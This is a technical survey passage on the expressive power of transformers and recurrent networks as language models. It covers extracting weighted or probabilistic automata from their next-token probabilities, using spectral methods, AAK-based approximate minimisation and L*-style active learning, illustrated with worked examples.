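### Transformers as classifiers and as language models

Most theorems about transformers concern classifiers, which read a complete string and output a single label or value at the last position. Yang and colleagues study what changes when a transformer is used as a language model, which produces an output after every prefix.

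One result is for an idealised transformer in which attention at each position selects a single earlier position instead of averaging over many, taking the most recent if several match equally well. The model has no position embeddings, which are extra inputs that encode each token's position, so every position starts with one of finitely many vectors. Each layer combines a position's vector with at most one other, so only finitely many vectors are possible after any number of layers. This is why the transformer behaves like a finite automaton.

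Yang and colleagues prove that, as language models, these transformers compute exactly the distributions of counter-free PDFAs. An automaton is counter-free if there is some number k such that, from any state, reading any string w k times leads to the same state as reading it k + 1 times. Every n-gram model meets this condition, because once w has been repeated enough times, reading it again leaves the last n − 1 symbols unchanged. The even-number PDFA does not, because each additional a switches its state, so these transformers cannot compute its distribution. They also cannot compute the two-source distribution, because no PDFA can.

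Classifiers and language models built from the same transformer compute different functions. A classifier of this kind has finitely many possible last vectors, so it can output only finitely many values. It therefore cannot compute the distribution of the source half, which gives every length a different probability. A language model can do this with a constant next-token distribution. A classifier can also give every string of a's the value 1, but no language model can, because the values would add up to infinity.

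For accepting and rejecting strings, the difference depends on the type of attention. With the one-position attention above, classifiers and language models can describe the same sets of strings. With softmax attention at fixed precision, language models can describe more. One example is the set of repetitions of ab:

- A language model needs only the current symbol. After an a it allows only b, and after a b, or at the start, it allows a or the end.
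- A classifier has to check the whole string from its last position. Fixed-precision classifiers of this kind cannot tell whether a symbol occurs once or several times in a row, so they give ab and aab the same verdict.

The advantage is small. Neither version can describe the repetitions of aab, because the symbol after an a depends on whether that a was the first or the second. Yang and colleagues find a similar gap for transformers that compute more precisely inside attention. Such a transformer with k layers can recognise strings of k alternating blocks of a's and b's, but it can predict the possible next symbols for strings of k + 2 blocks.

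These theorems do not cover position embeddings or precision that grows with the length of the string, and Yang and colleagues leave both to future work. Transformers also have no built-in equivalent of a WFA's running vector. In *Rational Transductors*, Mohri (2026) therefore attaches a small WFA with trainable matrices to a transformer and feeds its running vector into the layers. The combined model can represent every regular language, including those that require counting in cycles. Agarwal and colleagues propose an approximate conversion in the opposite direction, from a one-layer transformer to a WFA.

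### From possible networks to trained ones

These theorems all concern networks whose parameters can be chosen by hand, and they do not show that training finds such parameters. Svete and Cotterell think their one-hot encoding is unlikely to appear in trained networks, since these tend to spread information over many hidden units.

An experiment with transformers shows that training can fail even when a good solution exists. A WFA scores a string by multiplying matrices. Multiplying 64 matrices in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on, takes six rounds. In *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers*, Rizvi-Martel, Lizaire and colleagues (2024) use this kind of shortcut to argue that a transformer with about six layers should be able to approximate a WFA on strings of length 64. They trained transformers to reproduce the state sequences of several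 automata and reached a mean squared error below 0.001 for just over half of them. For some of the others, even the deepest transformers they tried were not accurate enough, and neither the number of states nor the size of the alphabet explained which automata were hard.

The impossibility results hold for every choice of parameters, so they apply to trained networks. However, they only rule out exact agreement on all strings. No step network computes the two-source distribution exactly, but one with six hidden units can implement the six-state PDFA from earlier, which approximates that distribution very closely.

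An equivalence theorem does not imply that the matching automaton is small. The PDFA for a step network can have up to 2ᴰ states, and the theorem does not establish whether a few dozen would approximate the network well. Researchers have to test this for each trained network by extracting an automaton and comparing the two.

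## How is a weighted automaton computed from a network's string probabilities?

Spectral extraction builds a weighted automaton from a finite block of the Hankel matrix, the table whose entry in row u and column v is the probability of the string uv. Any entry can be computed from the network, because the network assigns a probability to every string. The method uses only these probabilities, so it works for recurrent networks, transformers and models whose parameters are secret.

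Researchers first developed the algorithm to learn automata from samples of text. Later extraction work adapts the version in *Spectral learning of weighted automata* (Balle, Carreras and colleagues, 2013), which fills the table with frequencies counted in a sample. *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) fills it with a network's probabilities instead. This removes the sampling error, since the network gives the same exact probability for a string every time.

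### The algorithm

The user chooses the number of states r. For an alphabet of k symbols, the algorithm then has four steps:

1. Choose p prefixes and s suffixes. Both sets include the empty string, and the set of prefixes includes every prefix of its members.
2. Query the network to fill a block H with the entries H(u, v) = f(uv). For each symbol σ, also fill a shifted block H(σ), whose entry in row u and column v is f(uσv).
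3. Compute the singular value decomposition H = U · D · Vᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, and D is a diagonal matrix that lists the singular values in decreasing order. Keep only the r largest singular values and the matching columns, and set P = U · D and S = Vᵀ, so that H ≈ P · S.
4. Read off the weights of the automaton:

α = h(row) · S⁺

β = P⁺ · h(column)

A(σ) = P⁺ · H(σ) · S⁺ for each symbol σ

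Here h(row) is the row of H for the empty prefix, and h(column) is the column for the empty suffix. The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which extends the inverse to non-square matrices. With the choices in step 3, P⁺ is D⁻¹ · Uᵀ and S⁺ is V.

The formulas follow from the factorisation of the Hankel matrix described earlier. If the rows of P are running vectors and the columns of S are the suffix vectors A(v) · β, then H = P · S and H(σ) = P · A(σ) · S. Multiplying the second equation by P⁺ on the left and S⁺ on the right isolates A(σ). The decomposition determines P and S only up to a change of basis, which does not affect the values the automaton assigns to strings.

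The result is exact if H has the same rank as the infinite Hankel matrix and r equals that rank. No finite block can guarantee this for an unknown network. For example, a block that contains only strings of up to 50 symbols cannot reveal whether the network treats longer strings differently.

The blocks have (k + 1) · p · s entries in total. Eyraud and Ayache use between 100 and 3,000 prefixes and as many suffixes. With 3,000 of each, an alphabet of four symbols gives 45 million entries, and one of 23 symbols gives 216 million. Many entries repeat the same string, so there are fewer strings than entries, but the computation still grows in proportion to the size of the alphabet. Eyraud and Ayache left out one benchmark because it had 6,722 symbols, which would have required 67 million entries even with 100 prefixes and 100 suffixes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50 billion entries with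 1,000 prefixes and 1,000 suffixes.

### The two-source example

Suppose that a network computes the two-source distribution exactly. With ε and a as both the prefixes and the suffixes, the blocks are:

H = [[5/8, 7/32], [7/32, 11/128]]

H(a) = [[7/32, 11/128], [11/128, 19/512]]

Together they have eight entries but only four different strings: ε, a, aa and aaa. Any exact factorisation H = P · S will do. The simplest sets P to the identity matrix and S to H itself, which gives

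A(a) = H(a) · H⁻¹ = [[0, 1], [−1/8, 3/4]]

This is the automaton that the proof of the rank theorem produced earlier. Its eigenvalues solve λ² − (3/4)λ + 1/8 = 0, so they are 1/2 and 1/4, the continuation probabilities of the two sources. Changing the basis does not change the eigenvalues, so every exact factorisation gives the same two.

The singular values of H are about 0.7026 and 0.0083. The factorisation in step 3 leads to these weights:

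| State | Initial weight | Stopping weight | Transitions on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.662 | 0.942 | to 1: 0.360; to 2: 0.014 |
| 2 | −0.003 | −0.334 | to 1: 1.139; to 2: 0.390 |

Apart from rounding, this automaton gives every string of a's its correct probability, including the infinitely many that nobody queried. But neither state corresponds to a source, and 1/2 and 1/4 do not appear in the table. In this case, changing to a basis of eigenvectors makes the matrix diagonal and recovers the original PFA. An automaton over several symbols has one matrix per symbol, and usually no single basis makes all of them diagonal.

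Keeping only the larger singular value gives a one-state automaton that assigns the value 0.624 × 0.360ⁿ to a string of n a's. The values of ε, a and aa are 0.624, 0.224 and 0.081, close to the true probabilities of 0.625, 0.219 and 0.086. But the value of the string of ten a's is about 11 times too small, and the values of all strings sum to 0.974 instead of 1.

Keeping a small singular value is also risky, because the formula for A(σ) divides by it. If the network gives aaa a probability that is 0.001 too high, the transition weight of 3/4 becomes 0.857, a change more than 100 times the error. The eigenvalues move to 0.574 and 0.283, and the value of ten a's more than doubles. The number of states therefore has to be large enough to capture the network's behaviour but small enough to leave out singular values that mostly reflect noise.

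### Choosing strings and states without training data

Ayache and colleagues assume the network's training data are unavailable. They generate random strings by drawing each symbol with equal probability, up to a maximum length. They add every prefix of each string to the set of prefixes and every suffix to the set of suffixes, until the sets are large enough.

With a large alphabet, the network assigns a very low probability to almost every string produced this way. Eyraud and Ayache therefore also tried drawing each symbol from the network's own next-token distribution, so that the block contains strings the network tends to generate. They compared the two methods on 48 networks trained on data from randomly generated automata and hidden Markov models. On average, the most likely next symbol differed between the extracted automaton and the network after 26% of prefixes when the strings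 came from the network, and after 34% when they were uniformly random. Larger sets of prefixes and suffixes also generally improved the results.

Both papers try many values for the number of states, r. The rank theorem suggests using the number of nonzero singular values, but the Hankel matrix of a trained network rarely has any that are exactly zero. Trying many values takes little extra computation, because the queries and the decomposition are done only once. Without training data, one can compare the resulting automata with the network on new strings that the network generates.

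Eyraud and Ayache found that accuracy usually rises quickly as r grows, then falls, and often settles well below its best level. A likely reason is the sensitivity to small singular values seen in the two-source example. The best number of states was about 175 on average.

They also tested a shortcut for choosing r. The singular values of their networks typically fell by several orders of magnitude and then levelled off, so they set r to the number of values before the plateau. They describe the results as close to the best, but their detailed figures only partly support this. On 25 of the 48 networks, the disagreement about the most likely next symbol was more than 10 percentage points higher than with the best r. In the worst case, the shortcut chose 9 states where the best automaton had 100, and the disagreement was 59 points higher. The drop in singular values is therefore a reasonable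 starting point for the search for r, but it cannot replace the search.

### Negative probabilities

Nothing in the algorithm prevents an extracted automaton from giving a string a negative value. The two-source example shows how little it takes. Let c be any real number, and combine the two sources as

c · half + (1 − c) · quarter

A two-state WFA computes this function for every c. It has the same transitions and stopping weights as the original PFA, and its initial weights are c and 1 − c. The function's values over all strings always sum to one. For c between 0 and 1, the function is an ordinary mixture. Denis and Esposito show that it remains a probability distribution up to c = 3, where the initial weights are 3 and −2. There, the empty string has the value 3 × 1/2 − 2 × 3/4 = 0, and every other string has a positive value. At c = 3.1, the empty string's value is 3.1 × 1/2 − 2.1 × 3/4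 = −0.025, so the function is no longer a distribution. If the true distribution is the one at c = 3, an arbitrarily small error in the wrong direction means that the extracted automaton no longer computes a probability distribution.

At the other end of the range, the problem is harder to notice because the automaton appears valid if only short strings are tested. At c = −0.001, all strings of up to ten a's have positive values, but the string of 11 a's has a value of about −0.00000007, and every longer string also has a negative value.

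The usual accuracy guarantees allow negative probability estimates. Zhao and Poupart (2014) point out in *A Sober Look at Spectral Learning* that the guarantees bound the absolute error of an estimate. If a string's true probability is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.001, the estimate may be as low as −0.0009.

Zhao and Poupart measured how often a spectral algorithm assigns negative probabilities to test sequences, using data generated from two hidden Markov models. The small model had 4 states and 8 symbols, and the large one had 50 states and 100 symbols. They describe negative values as frequent but report the share of affected sequences only as curves, on axes that end at 40% for the small model and 50% for the large one. Negative values tended to be less common with more training data and a more accurate choice of rank. In slides about the same work, they also list the length of the test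 sequences as a factor.

Those errors came partly from sampling, which does not affect extraction from a network, but negative values are also common in extracted automata. Ayache and colleagues report the share of test strings with negative values for 47 of their synthetic problems, using the settings that best matched the network's distribution. The share ranged from 0% to 41%, with a median of 8.6%, and exceeded 20% for 14 automata. The remaining causes of negative values are a block that is too small, a network of infinite rank, and the truncation of the singular values.

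A negative value can be a small error. If the true probability of a string is 0.000001, a value of −0.000001 is closer to it than 0.00001 is. Sums over many strings can also still be accurate. But a negative value has no logarithm, so the usual measures of fit are undefined. Negative values also make it impossible to sample from the automaton or interpret its next-token values as probabilities.

### Why no algorithm can check validity

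For a WFA with rational weights, one can check quickly whether the values sum to one, but, as noted earlier, no algorithm can decide in every case whether they are all non-negative. The proof by Denis and Esposito starts from a Rabin automaton, which accepts each string w with some probability r(w). For a given threshold t, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some string has r(w) < t. Denis and Esposito turn this question into one about validity. With k symbols in the alphabet, they define

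g(w) = (r(w) − t) / (k + 1)ˡ⁺¹, where l is the length of w

A WFA can compute g, and g(w) is negative exactly when r(w) is below the threshold. The denominators make the sum finite. There are kˡ strings of length l, and the sum of kˡ / (k + 1)ˡ⁺¹ over all lengths is exactly one. The total of g is therefore a weighted average of r(w) minus t, and one can compute it by solving linear equations. There are three cases:

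- If the total is negative, some string must have r(w) < t.
- If the total is zero, either every string has r(w) = t or some string is below t. The equality test for WFAs can tell these apart.
- If the total is positive, dividing g by it gives a function whose values sum to one. This function is a probability distribution exactly when no string has r(w) < t.

An algorithm that could check validity would settle the last case and therefore the whole question about Rabin automata, which is impossible.

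Testing all strings in order of length will eventually find one with a negative value if the automaton has one, but otherwise the search never ends. A person may still be able to prove that a particular automaton is valid, as in the example with c between 0 and 3.

Allowing only automata of a special form can guarantee validity, but it also excludes some distributions. Denis and Esposito prove that if an algorithm can list all the members of a family of rational-weight WFAs, and every member is valid, then some distribution that a rational-weight WFA can compute is not computed by any member of the family. PFAs are one such family, and they cannot compute distributions that require negative weights.

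### Remedies for negative values

The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces negative values with zero or a tiny positive number. Ayache and colleagues use 10⁻³⁰. They argue that this does little harm because the network gives the affected strings extremely low probability. At high ranks, an automaton extracted from a network trained on truck fuel-consumption data gave negative values to more than 40% of the test strings, yet the measure of fit stayed close to the best possible. That measure weights each string by its probability under the network, so this is good evidence that the affected strings have little total probability. It is much weaker evidence that the automaton is right about any particular rare string. For example, if a string has one millionth of the total weight, replacing its value with 10⁻³⁰ adds only about 0.0001 to the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity.

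Clipping also changes the total. At c = 3.1 in the example, setting the value of the empty string to zero raises the sum from 1 to 1.025, so all the other values must be divided by 1.025. This is easy here because only one string has a negative value. In general, we would have to add up all the negative values, and we cannot do this with linear algebra because a WFA usually cannot compute the clipped function. The earlier exact calculations, such as the probability of a regular set, then apply only to the unclipped automaton.

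For next-symbol prediction and for sampling, it is enough to clip locally instead. After each prefix, the automaton gives one number for each possible next symbol and one for stopping. If at least one number is positive, setting the negative ones to zero and dividing the rest by their sum gives a next-symbol distribution. Zhao and Poupart note that this still gives the correct distribution in the limit of unlimited data, but it may increase the error on a finite sample, and they leave open what guarantee holds in that case.

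A more ambitious remedy is to require non-negative weights from the start. A singular value decomposition factors H quickly because it allows negative entries in P and S, but finding non-negative factors of a given size is NP-hard. Zhao and Poupart conjecture that spectral learning with non-negativity constraints is NP-hard too.

Non-negative factors would not be sufficient either. The block H in the two-source example has only positive entries, so the identity matrix times H is already a non-negative factorisation, yet it led to a transition weight of −1/8. A different non-negative factorisation works:

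P = [[1/2, 1/2], [1/4, 1/8]]

S = [[1/2, 1/4], [3/4, 3/16]]

The rows of P are the running vectors of the original PFA, and the formulas return exactly that PFA. An algorithm would need to find factors that make all the resulting weights non-negative. Such factors may require many more states than the rank, or may not exist, as with the rotating distribution from earlier.

Expectation maximisation, the standard method for fitting hidden Markov models, avoids the factorisation. It starts from a valid model and repeatedly adjusts its probabilities to make the observed data more likely, so the probabilities never become negative. But it may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. In their experiments, Zhao and Poupart found this less of a problem than they had expected. The spectral algorithm was more accurate on the small model when it had enough data and the correct rank, but expectation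 maximisation was more accurate on the large one.

Squaring a WFA's output guarantees non-negative values without restricting the weights. If a WFA with n states computes g(w), a WFA with n² states computes g(w)². If the squares have a finite sum over all strings, it can be calculated, and dividing by it gives a distribution. Born machines, which Srinivasan and colleagues compare with weighted automata, get their probabilities this way, following the rule in quantum physics that a probability is a squared amplitude.

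Squared automata include some distributions that no PFA can generate. One example is the distribution based on the squared difference between the numbers of a's and b's, since a small WFA can compute the difference. But squared automata cannot exactly represent the two-source distribution, which is the sum of a term proportional to (1/2)ⁿ and a term proportional to (1/4)ⁿ. Squaring a sum of two exponential terms also produces a cross term, and adding more terms to the sum does not remove all the extra ones. Some quantum-inspired models avoid this by adding several squares. Two squares are enough here, because each source is the square of a one-state WFA.

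One can extract a squared automaton by applying the spectral algorithm to the square roots of the network's probabilities and squaring the result. On the two-source example with the same prefixes and suffixes, this gives a two-state automaton for the square roots. The squared values sum to 1.001 before normalisation. They are correct for strings of up to three a's, apart from the normalisation, but the probability for the string of ten a's is about 26% too high. The ordinary algorithm recovers the distribution exactly from the same four queries, so guaranteeing non-negative values loses some accuracy in this case.

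Local clipping takes little computation and is adequate for next-token prediction. A PFA or a squared automaton is safer for exact calculations that require a valid distribution, although it may fit the network less closely or need more states.

### The best automaton of a given size

Even without negative values, spectral extraction does not generally give the best automaton with r states. By the Eckart–Young theorem, truncating the singular value decomposition of H gives the closest matrix of rank r in the spectral norm. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, or the greatest length to which it can stretch a vector of length one. In this norm, the distance between H and its truncation is the largest singular value left out.

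The truncated matrix is usually not a Hankel matrix. In a Hankel matrix, all entries for the same string must be equal. For the two-source example with the prefixes and suffixes ε, a and aa, the best rank-one matrix has 0.0886 in row ε and column aa, but 0.0790 in row a and column a. Both entries should be the value of aa. No automaton has this matrix as its table, so the formulas produce an automaton with a different table, and the Eckart–Young theorem does not cover the automaton's error.

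Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2021), in *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling*, solve this problem for one-letter alphabets using a theorem that Adamyan, Arov and Krein proved in 1971. If finite-rank matrices can approximate an infinite Hankel matrix to any accuracy, then requiring a rank-r approximation to be a Hankel matrix does not increase the smallest possible error. The best automaton with r states therefore has an error equal to the (r + 1)th singular value of the infinite matrix. The proof also shows how to construct this automaton.

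For the two-source distribution, the infinite Hankel matrix has singular values of about 0.718 and 0.0152, so the best one-state automaton has an error of 0.0152. One can compare it with two one-state automata from the spectral algorithm:

| One-state automaton | Value of n a's | Error in the spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral algorithm on the 2×2 block | 0.624 × 0.360ⁿ | 0.022 |
| Spectral algorithm on the infinite matrix | 0.623 × 0.363ⁿ | 0.020 |
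| Optimal | 0.620 × 0.370ⁿ | 0.015 |

The construction works by turning the distribution into a function of a complex variable z, in which the probability of n a's is the coefficient of 1/zⁿ⁺¹. For the two-source example, the function is

(1/4) / (z − 1/2) + (3/8) / (z − 1/4)

The function becomes infinite at z = 1/2 and z = 1/4. These points, called poles, are the eigenvalues of the automaton's transition matrix. In general, the number of poles inside the unit circle, counted with multiplicity, equals the rank and therefore the number of states in the smallest WFA. Finding the best automaton with r states then means approximating this function by one with r poles. Researchers in control theory and signal processing had already studied this problem.

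A network's Hankel matrix may have infinite rank, and no one can query every entry. Lacroce and colleagues therefore fill in the probabilities of strings up to some length n and set the rest to zero. They construct the best approximation to this truncated matrix and prove that its error exceeds the optimum by at most twice the total probability of all strings longer than n. In the two-source example, strings of more than ten a's have a total probability of about 0.00024, so with n = 10 the error is within 0.0005 of the optimum. The proof requires the relevant singular values of the network's matrix to be distinct. If they are not, Lacroce and colleagues add a small amount of random noise to make them so.

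No WFA with the same number of states can be much closer to the network in this norm than the extracted one, and the error has a known bound. Ordinary spectral extraction lacks this guarantee, which holds even though equality between a recurrent network and a WFA is undecidable in general. The error can be bounded because the network's probabilities sum to one, which limits how much the unqueried strings can affect it.

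However, the spectral norm is a limited measure of closeness. Lacroce and colleagues prove that it bounds the square root of the sum of squared differences in probability, and therefore the difference for any single string, but the difference in the total probability of a set of strings can still be large. The optimal automaton also does not have to define a probability distribution. The values of the one in the table sum to 0.984, and the theorem does not rule out negative values.

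The restriction to one letter is more serious. With a single letter, a string is determined by its length, so a language model is a distribution over lengths. The method depends on this because it treats strings as whole numbers and joining two strings as addition. Addition gives the same result in either order, but with two letters, ab and ba are different strings. Ordinary numbers cannot represent strings in a way that keeps this difference, so the method can no longer use functions of a complex variable.

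*Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau, 2022) replaces the complex variable with one matrix variable for each letter, since the order of multiplication matters for matrices. It shows that the Hankel matrices of WFAs satisfy the conditions of a more general theorem, which Gelu Popescu proved in 2003. An optimal approximation therefore exists for larger alphabets too, but Popescu's proof does not show how to construct it, and the 2022 paper left this as an open problem. Without such a construction, people who extract WFAs from networks with several symbols have to use the truncated decomposition and measure afterwards how well the result matches.

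## How is a deterministic probabilistic automaton learned by asking for next-token probabilities?

Spectral extraction usually returns a nondeterministic automaton, and some of its values may be negative. Another family of methods builds a PDFA directly by comparing a network's next-token distributions after different prefixes and merging prefixes that behave alike into one state. Most of these methods derive from L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning DFAs.

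### Angluin's L*

L* learns an unknown DFA through two kinds of query. A membership query returns whether the target DFA accepts a chosen string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed DFA is correct and, if it is not, returns a counterexample, a string that one of the two DFAs accepts and the other rejects.

The algorithm keeps a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns. The entry in row p and column s is the verdict on the string ps. Prefixes with equal rows share a state until further queries separate them. Before the algorithm proposes a DFA, the table must meet two conditions:

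- It must be closed: if one extends any prefix in the table by one symbol, the resulting row equals a row already there. Otherwise some transition would have no destination, so the algorithm adds the extended prefix to the table.
- It must be consistent: if two prefixes have equal rows, their rows remain equal after the same symbol is added to both. Otherwise one state would need two successors for the same symbol, so the algorithm adds a suffix that separates the two prefixes.

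Suppose the target accepts strings of a's whose length is a multiple of three. The table starts with the empty string ε as its only prefix and suffix. The target accepts ε but rejects a, so the table is not closed, and a becomes a second prefix. The row for aa equals the row for a, so the table is now closed. The algorithm proposes a two-state DFA that accepts only ε.

An equivalence query returns the counterexample aaa, and the algorithm adds it and all its prefixes to the table. The rows for a and aa are equal, but one more a gives a rejected string in the first case and an accepted string in the second. The table is therefore inconsistent, and the algorithm adds a as a suffix:

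| Prefix | ε | a |
|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | reject |
| a | reject | reject |
| aa | reject | accept |
| aaa | accept | reject |

There are now three different rows, which give the three states of the correct DFA.

Each repair or counterexample leads to at least one more distinct row. Prefixes with different rows belong to different Myhill–Nerode classes, so the table can never have more distinct rows than the minimal DFA has states. L* therefore finishes and returns the minimal DFA.

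The query method for yes-or-no networks in the first section runs L* and uses the network to answer membership queries. In an extended version of that work, Weiss and colleagues report that L* sometimes returned a large, complex DFA even though a small one described the intended language. In these cases, the network had not learned that language.

### Why L* does not transfer directly

L* also works with more than two verdicts, so one could treat every next-token distribution as a separate verdict. This is enough if the network produces only finitely many distributions, but Weiss and colleagues point out that a recurrent network may produce an unbounded number. In the two-source example, every additional a changes the probability that the next token is a, so the row for a longer prefix never equals an earlier row and the table never becomes closed.

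The algorithm therefore has to treat similar numbers as equal. This would not work well with the probabilities of whole strings, which, unlike next-token probabilities, shrink as strings get longer. In the two-source example, every string of two or more a's has a probability below 0.09. With a tolerance of 0.1, all of these strings would look the same, whatever was likely to follow them.

### The algorithm of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav

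The 2019 algorithm of Weiss and colleagues fills in a table whose rows are prefixes. The entry in row p and column s is the probability of the last symbol of s, given p followed by the rest of s. The table starts with one column for each symbol and one for the end symbol, so each row contains at least the complete next-token distribution. The algorithm may later add a column such as ba, which holds the probability of an a after the prefix followed by b.

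Two rows match if each pair of corresponding entries differs by at most the tolerance t. The algorithm makes the table closed and consistent as L* does, but uses matching rows where L* uses equal rows.

As noted earlier, matching is not transitive, so it does not by itself determine how to group the prefixes. In the two-source example with t = 0.1, the value 0.375 for the empty prefix is close to 0.45 for aa, and 0.45 is close to 0.5, which the probability approaches after many a's, but 0.375 is not close to 0.5.

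Weiss and colleagues impose two requirements on the groups. Reading the same symbol from any two prefixes in a group must lead to the same group, so that the automaton is deterministic. Every two prefixes in a group must also match each other. A solution always exists, since every prefix can form its own group, but the aim is to use fewer groups. The procedure has four steps:

1. Form initial groups with a standard clustering algorithm, which may link prefixes through chains of matches.
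2. Split groups until the automaton is deterministic.
3. Split any group that contains two prefixes that do not match.
4. Split again where step 3 has broken determinism.

Weiss and colleagues illustrate this on a small PDFA with t = 0.1. After two counterexamples, the algorithm's table has six prefixes and five suffixes. Three of the suffixes are enough to show how the grouping works, because the columns for b and the end symbol separate no further prefixes:

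| Prefix | a | aa | ba |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| a | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| aa | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| aaa | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| bb | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first step groups ε, aa, aaa and b together, because aaa matches each of the other three. The prefixes a and bb form a second group. Reading an a after ε leads to the second group, but reading an a after aa leads back to the first, so ε must go in its own group. In the last column, aa and b differ by 0.2, so the third step separates them. The prefix aaa matches both and stays with aa. The resulting PDFA has four states.

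Each state's next-token distribution is an average of the distributions for the prefixes in its group, which gives more weight to more probable prefixes. If the table does not determine a transition, the algorithm chooses a group whose rows are close to the row for the extended prefix.

To answer the equivalence query, the algorithm draws up to 500 strings from the network and up to 500 from the proposed PDFA. It compares the two models' next-token distributions after every prefix of these strings. If any token's probability differs by more than t after a prefix, that prefix is a counterexample, and the algorithm adds it and all its prefixes to the table. If it finds no counterexample, it accepts the PDFA.

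### A run on the two-source example

The table initially contains only the empty prefix. With t = 0.1, the row for a matches the row for the empty prefix, since 0.417 is within 0.1 of 0.375, so the algorithm proposes a PDFA with one state that always continues with probability 0.375. This is first wrong by more than 0.1 at the prefix aaaa, where the true probability is 0.485. About one string in 30 begins with aaaa, so a sample of 500 almost certainly contains one.

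The table now has five prefixes, from ε to aaaa. They form one group through a chain of matches, but the values range from 0.375 to 0.485, so the third step divides the group in two. The result depends on where the cut falls:

- If the cut separates ε from the rest, the groups are already deterministic, and two states suffice. The first continues with probability 0.375 and the second with probability 0.435, the weighted average over its prefixes.
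- If the cut falls halfway, at 0.43, ε and a are in the same group. Reading an a after ε leads back to this group, but reading an a after a leads to the other one. The fourth step must separate ε from a, which gives three states.

Both PDFAs are within the tolerance after every prefix, so either would pass the equivalence test.

One state would be enough for this tolerance. If it continued with probability 0.44, it would be within 0.065 of the true value after every prefix. The algorithm does not find this state because it only groups prefixes whose probabilities are within t of one another, whereas a single state's probability can be within t of values that are up to 2t apart.

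### Stopping early

For a complex network, the table may take a very long time to close, or may never close. Weiss and colleagues therefore let the user limit the running time and the number of prefixes and suffixes. When the algorithm reaches the limit on time or prefixes, it builds a PDFA from the current table. It handles the most probable prefixes first, so that the table covers common strings before the algorithm reaches a limit.

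Two further thresholds exclude improbable symbols and suffixes. Since a softmax network gives every symbol a nonzero probability, a very improbable symbol may lead to many states that the network almost never reaches. With a threshold of 0.01, the algorithm extends a prefix by a symbol with probability below 1% only if a counterexample requires it. This saves time but leaves the PDFA largely unchecked on rare strings.

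Weiss and colleagues limited the algorithm to 5,000 prefixes and 100 suffixes. On small PDFAs of their own design, it finished and recovered the correct states and transitions. On networks trained on ten datasets from a sequence-prediction competition, it finished only once, when a tolerance of 0.1 led it to accept a PDFA with one state. For seven of the ten datasets, the final PDFA had nearly 5,000 states. The algorithm mostly adds a prefix only if it matches no prefix already in the table, so almost every prefix became a separate state.

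Choosing the tolerance t is largely trial and error. Weiss and colleagues first set t to one divided by the number of symbols, and later found that 0.1 often worked for larger alphabets too. They suggest starting with a large value and reducing it if the algorithm accepts a PDFA too quickly.

### What the algorithm guarantees

If the target is a language model, the result is always a PDFA, because an average of probability distributions is also a probability distribution. The learned automaton cannot contain the negative values that spectral extraction can produce.

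Weiss and colleagues also prove that, after every prefix in the table, each next-token probability in the PDFA is within t of the network's. The table contains every prefix of each of its members, so reading a member takes the PDFA through the correct groups to that member's own group. For each token, the network's probabilities within a group are within t of one another, so their average, which the PDFA uses, is within t of each. This guarantee holds even if the algorithm stops early, and the set of prefixes it covers keeps growing for as long as the algorithm runs.

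If an exact equivalence test accepted the PDFA, its next-token probabilities would be within the tolerance t of the network's after every possible prefix. However, no algorithm can perform this test for every ReLU network. This holds even when t is 0.1, because in the Turing machine construction by Chen and colleagues, the probability of the end symbol changes by more than 0.1 when the machine halts.

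Sampling gives a weaker assurance. If 1% of the network's strings contain a counterexample, the chance that none of 500 samples contains one is about 0.7%, but this rises to about 61% if only 0.1% of the strings do.

Small errors in the next-token probabilities can also produce a large error in the probability of a whole string, because the errors multiply. The two-state PDFA from the example gives the string of 10 a's about half its true probability, and the string of 20 a's about an eighth. Such strings are rare, so the total variation distance from the true distribution is only about 0.01.

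Suppose the total variation distance between two models' next-token distributions is at most δ after every prefix. Then the chance that the models start to generate different strings is at most δ at each step, so the total variation distance between their distributions over whole strings is at most δ times the average number of steps, including the final stop. With δ = 0.1 and an average length of 20 symbols, this bound is 2.1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

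The tolerance t compares symbols one at a time, so it also does not bound δ. Suppose one distribution gives probability 0.1 to each of ten words, and another gives 0.1 to each of ten other words. They match at t = 0.1, although their total variation distance is 1. A tolerance that is strict for two symbols can therefore be very loose for a large vocabulary.

### Replacing tolerance with an equivalence relation

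*Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022) avoids the clustering problem by replacing tolerance with quantisation. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ intervals of equal width and treats two distributions as equivalent if each symbol's probability falls in the same interval under both. The definition of equivalent prefixes is the same as before, except that it requires next-token distributions to be equivalent instead of identical.

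This relation is transitive, so it divides the prefixes into classes in exactly one way. As before, each class has a single successor for each symbol. A relation with these properties is a congruence.

With κ = 10 in the two-source example, the probability of another a is between 0.3 and 0.4 after the empty prefix and between 0.4 and 0.5 after every other prefix. The stopping probabilities divide the prefixes in the same way. The prefixes therefore form exactly two classes, which give the PDFA two states, and this result does not depend on a choice of where to divide them. Each probability in the PDFA is within 1/κ = 0.1 of the true one.

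However, quantisation's interval boundaries are arbitrary. With κ = 10, it separates 0.399 from 0.401 but treats 0.401 and 0.499 as equal. If a network has learned a probability of 0.4 with small errors in both directions, quantisation may therefore split one intended state into many. Weiss and colleagues had considered quantisation and thought it might be too aggressive at the edges of the intervals.

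Mayr and colleagues also replace the table with a classification tree. Each leaf is a state, and each inner node holds a suffix that separates the states below it. To find the state for a prefix, the algorithm starts at the root, queries the network on the prefix followed by the node's suffix, and takes the branch for the class of the returned distribution. It repeats this at each node until it reaches a leaf. If no branch fits, it adds a new leaf. For each prefix, the tree needs only the suffixes along one path, while a table needs an entry for every suffix. On randomly generated PDFAs, the tree-based algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than a table-based one that used tolerance and clustering.

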